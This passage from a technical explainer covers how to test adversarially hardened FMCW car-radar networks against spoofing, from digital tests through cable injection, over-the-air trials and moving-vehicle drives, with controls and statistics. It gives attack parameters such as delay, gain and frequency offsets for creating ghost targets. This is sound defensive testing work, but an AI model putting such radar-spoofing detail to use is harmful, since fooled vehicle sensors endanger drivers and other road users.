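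The radar's characteristics should determine the range from which each parameter is drawn. The link equations given earlier limit the gain, and the receiver's filter limits the delay to ±0.4 µs for a slope of 25 MHz/µs and a 10 MHz band. The phase can take any value. Separate oscillators also run at slightly different frequencies, and an error of one part in ten million at 77 GHz is 7.7 kHz, which the radar would measure as a speed of 15 m/s. Without this offset, the ghosts in the training data would have unrealistically well-controlled speeds.

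A few physical parameters can sometimes define an attack in place of the waveform. In *Anti-Sensing*, Oshim, Doering and colleagues (2025) mislead a heart-rate sensor with a small oscillating device worn on the wrist, to protect the wearer's privacy. Their attack budget limits the amplitude and frequency of the device's movement. For a reflective object on a car, the corresponding parameters are the echo strengths that Zhu and colleagues varied.

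### From stored data to a moving car

Each stage of testing adds more of the real attack path but makes failures harder to explain, so it makes sense to go through the stages in order.

| Stage | What the tester changes | What the stage adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | The network's input | Direct test of the trained budget | All radar processing |
| Signal-level simulation | Stored raw samples | Transforms and detection | A real receiver and propagation |
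| Cable | The electrical signal entering the receiver | Mixing, filtering, overload and real noise | Antennas and reflections |
| Over the air | A radio signal or object near a stationary radar | Antennas, path loss and multipath | Movement |
| Moving vehicle | The same, on a closed track | Changing distance and angle, tracking | The variety of public roads |

Injecting the signal through a cable lets the tester set its delay and power exactly and repeat the same attack hundreds of times. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, used a wired link to give a radar false distances and speeds that were consistent with each other, as a real vehicle's would be. Testing a hardened network this way would show whether the simulated receiver used in training resembles the real one. Many car radars have their antennas on the circuit board, so the tester may need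 a modified unit to attach the cable.

Over-the-air tests are harder. Dorje and colleagues recorded about 40,000 attack waveforms between two radars, and often needed many attempts to get a usable one because the radars were difficult to synchronise. They then added the waveforms to clean recordings in software. This method includes some real hardware effects and still allows thousands of trials, but it cannot show how the receiver responds when a strong signal and the echoes arrive together and overload it. Tests with real transmissions should take place in a shielded chamber or at a site with permission to transmit, because the signal could disturb other cars' radars.

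Movement changes the attack from frame to frame. A car at 50 km/h covers 0.7 m in 50 ms, or almost five range cells in the earlier example. As the distance falls from 50 m to 5 m, a direct signal becomes 20 dB stronger. A signal may be too weak to matter at first and overload the receiver a few seconds later, so results at one distance cannot represent a whole approach.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have tested an adversarially trained FMCW radar network against a signal sent over the air. Guesmi and Alouani worked with a different kind of radar and tested their hardened network on recorded signals, while Zhu and colleagues tested their retrained detectors only in simulation.

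The first such test should include an ordinarily trained network as a control. If the attack fails against both networks, the signal may not have reached the radar as intended, so the result is not evidence that the training worked. The tester should also repeat the drives with the transmitter switched off and with random signals of the same power. In tests with reflective objects, an ordinary metal sheet of the same size can replace the random signals as a control.

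Raw recordings make the comparison easier because both networks can process the same drive afterwards. But a signal optimised against the ordinary network is only a transferred attack on the hardened one. A fair test needs a second set of drives with a signal optimised against the hardened network.

The number of drives matters more than the number of frames. If an attack hides the target from the ordinary network in 18 of 20 drives and from the hardened one in 10 of 20, the difference is about three standard errors, enough to show that the training helps. Showing that the hardened network is safe takes far more drives. Even if it detected the target in all of 40 drives, its true failure rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence, and that bound would apply only to the attacks tested.
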